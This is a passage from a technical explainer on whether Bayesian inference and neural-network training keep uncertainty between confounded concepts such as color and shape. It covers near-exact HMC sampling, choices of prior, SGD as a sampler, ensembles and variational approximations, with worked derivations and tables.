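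Other commenters called the polynomial pathological and argued that neural networks behave better. If a function needs only three hidden units and the network has four, the spare unit's weights can vary without changing the output, which lowers the coefficient. Skalse accepted that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, but said this is an extra assumption about the parameter-function map that does not follow from the theory. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalize well.

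Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, gives another reason to distinguish simplicity from shortness, using the example of a machine that runs a program but sometimes misreads a symbol. A symbol that must be read correctly every time adds ½ to the learning coefficient. A symbol that can be misread once without changing the program's answer adds at most ⅓. Two programs can therefore have the same length and fit the data equally well, yet the posterior increasingly favors the one that still works after a misreading as data accumulates. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in neural networks.

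For confounded concepts, more data could therefore make the less probable concept the more probable one. Suppose color is ahead by 32 to 1 after 100 examples, but shape's learning coefficient is lower by 0.5. By the formula, the odds are even at about 102,000 examples, and shape is ahead after that (own derivation). A learner could start out confident in color, become unsure, and end up confident in shape without ever seeing a red square.

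### When a few conflict examples get in

Many real training sets are only nearly confounded. They contain a few red squares, whose labels distinguish the concepts. Suppose the color rule is 20 bits simpler than the shape rule, and the learner assumes that 1% of labels are wrong. A "no" label on a red square has probability 0.99 under the shape rule and 0.01 under the color rule, so each one favors the shape rule by 99 to 1, or 6.63 bits (own derivation).

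| Red squares labeled "no" | Posterior odds, color to shape | Color rule's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 10,592 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 107 to 1 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 1.08 to 1 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 1 to 92 | 1.1% |

After two such examples, the learner still meets neither the label criterion nor the rival criterion. After three it is almost evenly divided, and after four it is confident in shape. Even a million-to-one gap therefore lasts for only a few informative examples, but there is very little warning before it closes. With 10% label noise, each example provides only 3.17 bits of evidence, and it takes seven to put shape ahead. Without noise, a single red square is enough to decide between the two hypotheses, however large the gap.

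Young analyzes a version of the two-region construction in which a small fraction of the training data comes from the conflict region and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. The uncertainty falls exponentially, but slowly, because conflict examples are rare. If one example in a thousand is a conflict and 1% of the conflict labels are wrong, at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty remains until about 520 examples. With a 20-bit gap, the learner instead begins with almost no doubt, becomes uncertain at around 3,000 examples, and then becomes confident again.

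Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict this kind of switch in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by treating learning as data compression. The best model is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to encode the labels using it. The model's description has a fixed length, while the encoded labels take more bits with every example. A more complex rule becomes the best model once the bits it saves on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. In the 20-bit example, with one conflict per thousand images, the shape rule saves about 0.0065 bits per image, so the switch comes at about 3,100 images (own derivation). If the concepts are completely confounded, the shape rule saves nothing and the switch never comes. The gap between the two rules then stays constant, whereas in the free-energy formula it drifts because the complexity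 term grows with log n.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on colored images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one setup, the digit always predicted the label and the color predicted it 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many. In a second setup, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit, but a pattern at the edge of the image showed which of two color codes applied, so pattern and color together predicted every label. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit to the pattern, so here more data moved them away from the intended concept. Across many variations of the two setups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

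That agreement is impressive, but it is partly due to how Marty and colleagues measured model complexity. They trained networks on each feature and added up the excess loss until the networks learned it, so a "simple" feature is one that such networks learn from few examples. This measure may also explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' study memorized exceptions instead of switching to a banded feature, since a feature with a short rule can still be hard to learn.

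The predicted switches were also sharp, while the trained networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that, near a switch, a network may use part of the complex feature along with what remains useful in the simple one. A Bayesian learner near the switch would split its posterior between the two rules and be unsure about a conflict input. The experiments measured accuracy and reliance on each feature but not confidence, so we can't tell whether the networks were unsure too.

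## What does near-exact inference over network weights show?

Near-exact inference shows that an exact posterior can preserve uncertainty that a single trained network lacks. The amount of uncertainty depends on choices about the prior over weights that may barely affect accuracy on ordinary images. Near-exact inference means sampling the posterior accurately enough that the results reflect the model and its prior rather than a shortcut in the calculation. Researchers have done this for image networks using enormous amounts of computation, but mostly to measure accuracy on damaged or altered images. A much smaller model that can be solved by hand shows what to look for in their results.

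### Two features and one equation

The model is linear regression with two inputs (own derivation). Color is +a for red and −a for blue, and shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The model's output is the weighted sum of these inputs. Labels are +1 for yes and −1 for no, and there is no noise, so the output must equal the label exactly. Each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation t.

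A red circle labeled yes gives one equation:

a × w_color + w_shape = 1

A blue square labeled no gives the same equation with every sign reversed, so more examples of either kind add nothing. For a red square, the output is a × w_color − w_shape, which the equation turns into 1 − 2w_shape. The red square therefore gets a no only when the shape weight is above 1/2. The posterior probability of a yes is

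P(yes) = Φ((a² − 1) / (2ta√(a² + 1)))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below a given value. The MAP output is (a² − 1)/(a² + 1), which doesn't depend on t.

| Strength of color relative to shape (a) | MAP output | P(yes), t = 1 | P(yes), t = 0.5 | P(yes), t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 63% | 75% | 99.96% |
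| 10 | 0.98 | 69% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 69% | 84% | almost 100% |

At a = 10, the MAP output is 0.98, nearly a full yes, for either value of t. With t = 1, the exact posterior still assigns a 31% probability to a no, which meets both the label criterion and the rival criterion. With t = 0.1, the probability of a no is about one in 2.4 million.

With t = 1, making the color signal stronger never raises the probability of a yes above about 69%. When color is very strong, a tiny color weight can satisfy the equation whatever the shape weight is. The data then put almost no constraint on the shape weight, which keeps its prior distribution and exceeds 1/2 about 31% of the time. In the perceptron described earlier, only the sign of the output mattered, so a strong enough color signal could outweigh the shape signal, and the color rule's share reached 93.7% at the same ratio of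 10.

The training data can also mislead an analyst who uses them to choose t, because they include no red squares. The value that makes the training labels most probable is 1/√(a² + 1), which is about 0.1 when a is 10. If the analyst always picks that value, the learner stops meeting the label criterion when color is about 2.9 times as strong as shape, and the rival criterion at about 4.9 times.

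### Weights that the data leave free

The shape weight is an example of a more general effect. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to explain why Bayesian neural networks can do badly on altered images. (Covariate shift means that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, but the correct labeling rule stays the same.) The paper's simplest case is a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the output during training. If the prior treats those weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. The MAP estimate sets them to their most probable value under the prior, which is usually zero.

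If a corner pixel lights up in a test image, each posterior sample multiplies it by a different random weight, while the MAP network multiplies it by zero.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear equation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks whose first-layer weights and constants have independent bell-curve priors of equal width. For each first-layer unit, the combination of weights corresponding to the equation keeps its prior distribution, and the MAP estimate sets that combination to zero. In the two-feature example, color minus *a* times shape is zero for every training object. It is 2*a* for a red square, so the free combination affects how the network responds to a red square.

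This mechanism makes a Bayesian network less certain of its answer about a conflict input, but the uncertainty doesn't have to come from a rival concept. For example, the regression could have a third input, a stray pixel that is always zero in training (own derivation). If the pixel has the value 2 in a picture of a red circle, the output is 1 + 2w_pixel. With t = 1, the probability of a yes is 69%, the same as for a red square when color is very strong. Both the color rule and the shape rule label the red circle yes, so this is a false alarm. The two cases can't be distinguished by the probability of the label, because a very strong color signal leaves the shape weight as unconstrained as the pixel weight.

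The proof also requires an exact linear equation, which confounded concepts don't always produce. Suppose the red circles come in slightly different shades, so their color values vary around a, while the shape value is always 1. The rule "yes to red" still fits every label. But the regression's output must be exactly 1 for every shade, which requires a color weight of 0 and a shape weight of 1 (own derivation). The regression therefore puts all its probability on the shape rule, whereas a classifier scored only on the sign of its output could keep both rules.

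For convolutional networks, the equation has to hold within every small image patch the first layer scans. Color and overall shape might be perfectly confounded across whole images without satisfying any such equation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out that later layers can also have free weights, for example when a hidden unit outputs zero on every training image. A unit that responded only to red corners would output zero for red circles and blue squares. A red square would activate it, and its outgoing weights would shift the answer in a random direction.

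### Exact inference and unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that a Bayesian network will be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, though people often expect it to be. They imagine a learner with only two hypotheses, which disagree about every input. The training data soon rule out one of them, and the learner is then certain about every input, including those far from the data. Uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the remaining hypotheses agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

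Confounded concepts satisfy this condition by definition, so the objection doesn't rule out a flag for the red square.

D'Angelo and Henning avoided approximation errors by studying infinitely wide networks, for which Gaussian-process formulas give the exact posterior. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the uncertainty of a ReLU network did not follow the distribution of the training points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the standard method for near-exact sampling, gave similar patterns for networks of moderate width. They also sampled the same network under two priors that differed in the spread of the weights. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly, much as in the regression with t = 1 and t = 0.1.

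They also applied an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. These examples are deliberately extreme, so they show that the two groups overlap in uncertainty, but not how often the network confuses them.

One alternative, an RBF (radial basis function) kernel, gave uncertainty that tracked the data well. With this kernel, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs depends only on the distance between them, so uncertainty is low near the training points and rises with distance. D'Angelo and Henning show that certain unusual network designs behave similarly. But a conflict input can be close to the training data. In the two-feature example with a = 10, a red square is 2 units from a red circle and 20 from a blue square. If correlation falls off over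 a distance of about 2, an RBF Gaussian process gives the red square a 78% probability of a yes (own derivation, with a prior variance of 1). If it falls off over about 10, the probability is above 99.999%. With the longer fall-off distance, the process would be confident about the ambiguous red square and uncertain about many distant objects that are not ambiguous.

D'Angelo and Henning also describe a conflict between accurate prediction and doubt. They generated data from a repeating curve and compared an RBF prior with a prior that favors repeating functions. The repeating prior gave about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 instead of 0.029), and its predictions continued the pattern with confidence into regions without data. The average log probabilities they report imply that the observed data also favored this prior by about 58 to 1. But the data can't show whether the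 curve keeps repeating outside the observed region, so confidence there carries the same risk as confidence about the red square.

### Sampling an image network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the most ambitious sampling experiment of that period in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats a weight setting as the position of a particle. HMC gives the particle a random push, simulates its path over a surface shaped by the posterior, and proposes the end of the path as the next sample. A final accept-or-reject step corrects for simulation errors. With unlimited time, HMC samples the exact posterior.

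They applied it to a 20-layer image network and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept the next 240, or 720 in all. Each sample required 70,248 passes through the training set and took about an hour on a cluster of 512 specialized processors. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with 500 passes for the ordinary network they used as a baseline.

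The average of the HMC samples classified 89.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single trained network. This advantage disappeared on damaged images, where HMC averaged 70.9% across 16 kinds of damage at five strengths, compared with 71.0% for the single network and 77.0% for an ensemble of 50 networks. With the strongest *pixelate* corruption, which still leaves the objects recognizable to people, accuracy was 44% for HMC and 69% for the MAP network.

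Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute these failures to free weights, and tested this explanation on handwritten digits. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images in those directions reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. In the directions where the images varied most, the two were similarly robust to noise. This is good evidence that near-exact samples preserve the variation in weights that the training data don't constrain, which the MAP estimate removes.

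The result doesn't show that the samples were uncertain whenever they were wrong. In tests of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the HMC average did worse than MAP in accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration under the strongest pixelation. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a network that was wrong but suitably uncertain should have lost less.

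Predictions on individual images are more direct evidence that near-exact inference preserves uncertainty. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues plotted the probability that each of 100 sampled networks assigned to the correct class for eight test images. For some images, the probability was near 1 in some networks and near 0 in others, so each network's prediction was confident but the average was not. We would hope to see the same pattern for a red square, with some networks classifying it by color and others by shape. But nobody had identified two concepts behind these disagreements, and the images came from the same distribution as the training data.

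The averages were also modestly useful for detecting unfamiliar images. They gave images from a similar collection with different classes lower confidence than CIFAR-10 images in about 86% of comparisons, and did the same for photographs of house numbers in 88%. An ensemble scored about 85% on both. Unfamiliar classes differ from conflict inputs, though, because a red square combines familiar features and has two plausible labels within the original task.

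Accuracy on ordinary images is little help in choosing the prior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a wide range of prior spreads gave good results on the standard test sets. But in the two-feature regression, the prior's spread determined how much doubt about the red square remained.

### Ten pixels that predict the digit

A small test by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, on a dataset called Shift-MNIST, is the closest of these experiments to the red-square problem. The training images are handwritten digits with ten added pixels that match the labels perfectly, so the training data can't distinguish "go by the digit" from "go by the pixels". The test images lack the added pixels, so the digit is the only useful cue.

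The researchers compared a MAP network, an ensemble of ten MAP networks and an HMC average with a bell-curve prior, for both a fully connected and a convolutional network.

| Method | Fully connected: accuracy | Fully connected: log-likelihood | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.70% | −0.527 | 48.63% | −2.206 |
| Ensemble | 88.73% | −0.527 | 72.99% | −1.041 |
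| HMC | 90.83% | −0.598 | 64.27% | −1.326 |

For the convolutional network, the HMC average was much more accurate than the MAP network but less accurate than the ensemble. Judging by the log-likelihoods, the HMC average also seems less prone to confident mistakes than MAP. The MAP network was right almost half the time, yet its log-likelihood was barely better than the −2.303 it would have scored by giving all ten digits equal probability, so it must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers.

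For the fully connected network, HMC had the best accuracy and the worst log-likelihood. The averages don't show whether its confidence was too low when it was right, too high when it was wrong, or both.

Neither measure shows whether a learner flagged the ambiguity, because both are higher when the learner chooses the concept the test designer had in mind. Suppose a test contains only red squares and shape is the correct rule. A learner that was certain of shape would have perfect accuracy and a log-likelihood of zero, despite missing the color rule. A learner split evenly between the rules would have a log-likelihood of −0.69, but it would flag every square.

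Shift-MNIST also doesn't contain inputs on which the pixel rule and the digit rule give conflicting answers. When the added pixels are missing, the pixel rule gives no clear answer, so it can't contradict the digit rule. A direct test would use a handwritten 3 with the pixel signal for 7. It would count how many posterior samples classify the image as a 3 and how many as a 7, then compare that split with their disagreement about an ordinary 3.

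The number of samples would limit such a test. The Shift-MNIST averages used 90 samples from a single chain. If a rival concept had one ninth of the posterior, about ten of the 90 samples should follow it. If it had 1%, just enough to meet the rival criterion, the chance that no sample followed it would be 40% (own derivation). With a complexity gap of ten bits, the chance of missing the rival would be 92%, and even 720 samples would miss it about half the time. These figures assume independent samples, but successive samples in a chain usually resemble one another, which makes a rare rival easier to miss.

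Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues ran a chain for 1,200 samples to check that 100 were enough. Accuracy changed little on most kinds of altered digits. This suggests that 100 samples are enough to estimate accuracy, which depends on the most common answers, but not that they are enough to detect a concept that only one sample in a thousand follows.

A chain can also get stuck near one concept. For the CIFAR-10 network, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that some weights clearly had different distributions in different chains. One chain's most likely class still matched that of the other two chains' average on 94% of ordinary test images, but on only 86% of damaged ones. The samples may therefore be less reliable on altered inputs, where a test for ambiguity would need them. The researchers acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out a large undiscovered region of the posterior.

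### Priors that remove the doubt

If free weights cause mistakes on noisy images, one remedy is to constrain them. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed the EmpCov (empirical covariance) prior, which gives first-layer weights a wide spread in directions where the training inputs vary and a very narrow one where they don't. It improved accuracy on many kinds of damaged images but not on Shift-MNIST, where accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0% for the fully connected network and stayed at about 64% for the convolutional one. Log-likelihood got worse for both networks. The researchers explain that the added pixels vary a lot in the training set, so the prior encourages large weights on them.

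The EmpCov prior can remove almost all doubt about the red square (own derivation). In the two-feature example, the training objects vary only along the line from blue squares to red circles, so the prior has very little spread in the direction that separates color from shape. If that spread is 0.01 and color is 10% stronger than shape, the probability of a no is less than one in a billion, compared with 47% for an ordinary prior and t = 1. The probability stays at 50% only if the two features are exactly equal in strength, because they are then symmetric.

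Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, contrast EmpCov with the older Zellner g-prior, which instead gives weights a wider spread where the inputs vary less. As two features become perfectly confounded, that spread grows without limit, and the probability of a yes for the red square approaches 50% (own derivation). The same training inputs can therefore lead to near-certainty or an even split, depending on how the prior uses them. Wang and Aitchison suspect that EmpCov suits images, where directions with little variation are usually uninformative, and that the g-prior suits problems whose useful features have very different scales. Neither argument was about confounded concepts, where the direction that matters is the one along which the training inputs don't vary.

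Another remedy is a cold posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power above 1, concentrating it on the most probable settings. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a very cold posterior made a small network about as robust to noise as ordinary training did. In the two-feature regression, a temperature of 0.01 (a power of 100) makes the posterior ten times narrower along the free direction, the same effect as reducing t from 1 to 0.1 (own derivation).

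Wang and Aitchison's own method, ShiftMatch, changes the test data and leaves the posterior samples as they are. It adjusts a batch of test images so that their averages and correlations match those of the training set, and it can make the same adjustment in later layers. On the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images, it improved the HMC average's performance by 24.6%, about twice the gain for an ensemble. The adjustment works well when the new correlations come from damage, but in a test for ambiguity it would remove the correlations that serve as evidence.

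Suppose a test batch contains all four combinations of color and shape equally often, and ShiftMatch adjusts only the two inputs of the regression (own derivation). Color and shape were perfectly correlated in training, so the method changes the test inputs to make them perfectly correlated too. With a = 10, a red square becomes a red circle with 90% of the usual signal strength. Every weight setting that fits the training data then gives it an output of 0.90, so the posterior samples no longer differ in their predictions.

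## Does ordinary training hide doubt that the exact posterior would keep?

Ordinary training can hide doubt that the exact posterior would keep. This happens in a model with only two weights, but it is less clear whether it happens in large image networks. Training seems to find each function with roughly the probability that the posterior gives it, but the match is too loose to resolve a difference of a few bits, and no published comparison appears to have used conflict inputs.

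A single network's confidence is not evidence about whether the posterior is concentrated on one rule. Suppose the color rule has 8/9 of the posterior and the shape rule has 1/9. A network drawn from this posterior follows one of the rules confidently, so the doubt shows up only across many networks. If a training run works like a random draw, about one run in nine should follow shape. A long series of runs that all follow color would then be evidence that the posterior concentrates on color.

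Ruling out a 10% share for shape with 95% confidence takes 29 runs that all follow color, and ruling out a 1% share takes 299 (own derivation). Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiments from ten starting points. If shape had 1/9 of the posterior, ten runs would all follow color about 31% of the time (own derivation).

### Counting what training finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tests whether training runs work like random draws. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each small adjustment of the weights from a few examples.) In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped once the network labeled all of them correctly. They then recorded its list of labels for 100 test images. They did this a million times, starting from different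 random weights, and used the frequency of each list to estimate the probability that training finds the corresponding function.

They estimated the posterior with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the network. They replaced the two labels with −1 and +1, which gives an exact formula for the posterior over the network's outputs. They drew a million sets of outputs from this posterior, converted each output to a label by its sign, and counted the lists again.

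About 10³⁰ lists are possible, yet a few dozen accounted for 90% of the training runs, and the same few dozen dominated the posterior draws. The 913 lists that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. For these lists, the probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of the posterior probability. The researchers found similar correlations for convolutional networks that classified clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that the prior, rather than anything special about gradient descent, is the main reason networks generalize.

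The neural tangent kernel, which assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitesimally small steps, matched the posterior less well. The functions it produced made up only 77.5% of the posterior draws, and it very strongly favored one function with two errors. This idealized training was therefore more concentrated than the posterior, which would hide doubt.

### Where the agreement is weakest

A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, which is a lot for two confounded concepts. If training multiplied posterior odds of 8 to 1 by ten, the odds would become 80 to 1, and the shape rule's share would fall from 11% of posterior samples to 1.2% of trained networks (own derivation). Errors might average out over the many functions that make up a concept, but not if they are all in the same direction.

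The proposed explanation for the agreement is that each function that fits the data has a basin in the loss landscape, with a volume proportional to the function's posterior probability. Gradient descent starts at a random point and moves downhill, so more runs should end in a basin that is larger by many orders of magnitude. This argument works only if the volumes differ enough to outweigh everything else that affects where a run ends.

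To test this, the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, which weakened the posterior's preference for simple functions. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The error rate on the test images was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior.

Training should therefore match the posterior best when one concept has a far larger volume than its rival, and in that case there is hardly any doubt to hide. With a gap of 3 bits, one volume is only eight times the other, and which feature a network happens to learn first could easily matter more than that difference.

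The test images in these experiments were also ordinary. Errors on different images were nearly independent. If different runs had followed different concepts, whole groups of images would have changed labels together, as all the red squares would.

Some readers of the study treat a trained network as a draw from the distribution of starting weights, conditioned on fitting the data, and conclude that gradient descent contributes almost nothing of its own. Others accept this as a first approximation but expect the quirks of gradient descent to matter more as training gets longer. The study reports such effects on a small scale. When the number of examples per step increased from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%.

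### Hidden doubt with two weights

The exact posterior is known for the two-input perceptron from earlier (own derivation). If color is twice as strong as shape, the color rule has 70.5% of the posterior and the shape rule has 29.5%. Suppose we draw the starting weights from a standard bell curve and train the perceptron by gradient descent on the logistic loss, which falls as the perceptron gives the correct label a higher probability. Every training example then adds two units to the color weight for each unit it adds to the shape weight. These updates also push the output for a red square toward yes, so the result depends on how long training lasts.

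| When training stops | Share of runs that label the red square yes |
|---|---|
| As soon as every training label is correct | 60% |
| When each correct label has a probability of 79% | 70.5% |
| When each correct label has a probability of 98% | 90% |
| When each correct label has a probability of 99.9% | 99% |

Runs that stop as early as possible show more doubt than the posterior. Half of them start with weights that already fit, and these are exact posterior samples. The other half stop at the boundary between fitting and not fitting, where yes and no are equally common for the red square. Runs that continue long enough all follow color, even though the shape rule still has 29.5% of the posterior, so runs can all agree even when the posterior has not concentrated. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* cites a general theorem behind this behavior, which is that gradient descent with this kind of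 loss moves toward the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.

The 70.5% figure is calculated with a likelihood that depends only on whether each label is right. If the learner uses the logistic loss as its likelihood instead, larger outputs fit the labels better, so the posterior shifts toward them. After 1,000 examples, the exact posterior with the same bell-curve prior then gives the red square a 98.7% probability of a yes. The same trained networks can be overconfident under one likelihood and about right under the other, so we need to choose the likelihood before we can call their confidence an artifact.

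### Sampling with a single run

A single run could also sample the posterior if it kept moving among the weight settings that fit. Each step uses only a few examples, so its direction is noisy. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the weights would follow a Langevin equation if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point. This equation describes a particle that random kicks move around while a force pulls it downhill. With the right amount of noise, the time the particle spent near each solution would be proportional to the posterior probability there.

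Real gradient noise is uneven, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* warns that the theory may hold only over prohibitively long times. In practice, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), gradient descent with a constant step size moves toward one solution and then bounces around it. The weights it visits can approximate the posterior nearby. But if that solution classifies by color, nearby ones will too, so averaging over a thousand of them would not reveal the shape rule.

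### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that generalize poorly. If so, gradient descent could succeed just by landing where most of the volume is. Earlier tests gave conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative result came from at most 32 training examples and the positive ones from much larger datasets, so they tested sizes in between.

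Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, which allow too many settings to list, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running score for each combination of training and test accuracy, and makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has visited often. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally, the scores show how many weight settings each one has. The longest calculations took almost four weeks.

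Pakman and colleagues then compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the accuracy gradient descent reached. For the smallest network on handwritten digits, the most common accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training examples, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 300 examples, the two accuracies were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank with more examples in most comparisons, although for a deeper network it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples.

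These results show that gradient descent adds its own bias, at least in small networks with binary weights and little data. At 600 examples, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points more accurate than random sampling, so its solutions were not typical draws from the posterior under a uniform prior.

The shrinking gap between random sampling and gradient descent is less reassuring for confounded concepts than for ordinary images. More labeled digits restrict how any network that fits them can label other digits, which pushes both methods toward the same answers. But more red circles and blue squares don't restrict how a network can label a red square, so the two methods could agree on every ordinary test image and still differ on inputs where color and shape conflict.

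### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Practitioners often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that this measure can be too high or too low.

In the first case, each network trains on many versions of the same problem. In the two-region construction, a new coin toss in each version sets J, the hidden bit that determines the labels in region 1. The network learns to predict a region-1 label from region-0 data. The region-0 data contain no information about J, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 50%. With enough training, every network in the ensemble predicts 50%, and their disagreement disappears.

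Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and 10% label noise. During training, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. In a set of real posterior samples, half the networks would instead predict 10% and half would predict 90%, and their disagreement would give roughly the right value.

The prediction still shows the doubt. Each network gives the label a probability of 50%, the most uncertain a yes-or-no prediction can be, so the label criterion would flag the input. But someone who relied on the disagreement score would attribute nearly all of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty to noise, which accounts for only 0.325 nats (own derivation).

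Young's second case is closer to ordinary training, because each network fits one dataset. It concerns linear models with more weights than examples. Gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs, and leaves every other combination at its random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a test input x is

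α² × ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The exact posterior has the same formula with the prior's standard deviation, τ, in place of α. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Young checked the ensemble formula with 256 models at a time, each with 60 weights and 20 examples, and the median error was 1.9%.

In the two-feature regression with color ten times as strong as shape, the exact posterior gave a red square a 31% probability of being labeled "no" when the prior's standard deviation was 1. An ensemble whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 would give it a probability of about one in 2.4 million (own derivation). If the two standard deviations were swapped, the ensemble would give a probability of 31% and the posterior would give almost zero.

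The apparent contradiction with *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* arises because that study takes its prior from the distribution of random starting weights. When α equals τ, the linear ensemble consists of exact posterior samples. Young's objection applies when the prior comes from somewhere else, such as a penalty on large weights or a belief about which rules are plausible. Changing the size of the starting weights then changes the ensemble's doubt without changing what the learner should believe.

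### Colored digits

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested ensembles trained on confounded images. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9) and gave each class its own color, which covered the whole image in some datasets and a single corner pixel in others. They trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images and tested them on uncolored zeros, a digit the networks had never seen.

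When color matched the class in every training image and covered the whole image, the networks disagreed almost as much as possible. Each was nearly certain of its answer, but they chose different classes. Without added color, their uncertainty varied much more from image to image. With the single colored pixel, the networks disagreed at first but agreed more later in training. Wimmer and colleagues call this "a sort of model collapse".

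Neither the color rule nor the digit rule gives an answer for a colorless zero, so it isn't a conflict input, and the strong disagreement on it doesn't show that some networks followed color and others followed the digit. All three could have followed color and responded to its absence in different, arbitrary ways. Their accuracy on colorless digits from 1 to 9 suggests something like this. The ensemble trained on fully colored images got only about 41% right, compared with 97% for one trained without the shortcut, so it had learned little about the digits.

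The plots also show only the 20% of test images with the least confident predictions. If three networks each picked one of three classes at random, they would pick three different classes for 22% of images (own derivation), so we can't tell from the plotted images alone whether the disagreement is systematic or arbitrary. With five networks, Wimmer and colleagues again found strong disagreement on the fully colored images. A red 7 would have been a better test, because its color puts it in the first class and its digit in the third.

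Late agreement on the single-pixel images is also ambiguous. The networks may have settled on the same concept, or only on the same response to a missing pixel. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can rely on a shortcut without any conflict if every network learns the same one. This happened in Shah and colleagues' tests with a linear feature.

### What variational approximations lose

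A variational approximation replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a bell curve over the weights, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. According to *Bayesian GAN* (2017), such an approximation typically centers on a single mode, or peak, of the posterior and is too narrow. This happens because the usual measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes the approximation for covering weights with almost no posterior probability, but not for missing plausible ones.

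When two concepts occupy separate regions of the weights, an approximation that matches one region perfectly and ignores the rest has a mismatch of −log₂ s bits, where s is the matched region's share of the posterior (own derivation). If the color rule has 8/9 of the posterior, dropping the shape rule gives a mismatch of only 0.17 bits. If the two rules have equal shares, dropping either one gives a mismatch of 1 bit. A single bell curve wide enough to cover both regions would usually have a much larger mismatch, because it would also cover weights in between that don't fit the data.

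Doubt can also disappear when the posterior has only one region. In the two-feature regression, the weight settings that fit the data form a long slanted line. Many variational methods treat the weights as independent, so their distributions can't follow that line, and the best match is a small blob around the MAP estimate. Suppose color is twice as strong as shape, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 examples with a noise level of 0.1. The exact posterior then gives a 63% probability that the red square is a yes, while the independent approximation gives nearly 100% (own derivation). The approximation stops meeting the label criterion when color is only about 2% stronger than shape.

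In both examples, the model and prior stay the same and only the method of calculation changes. The approximation therefore causes the loss of doubt, as it did with the MAP estimate.

### Networks that learn to imitate Bayes' rule

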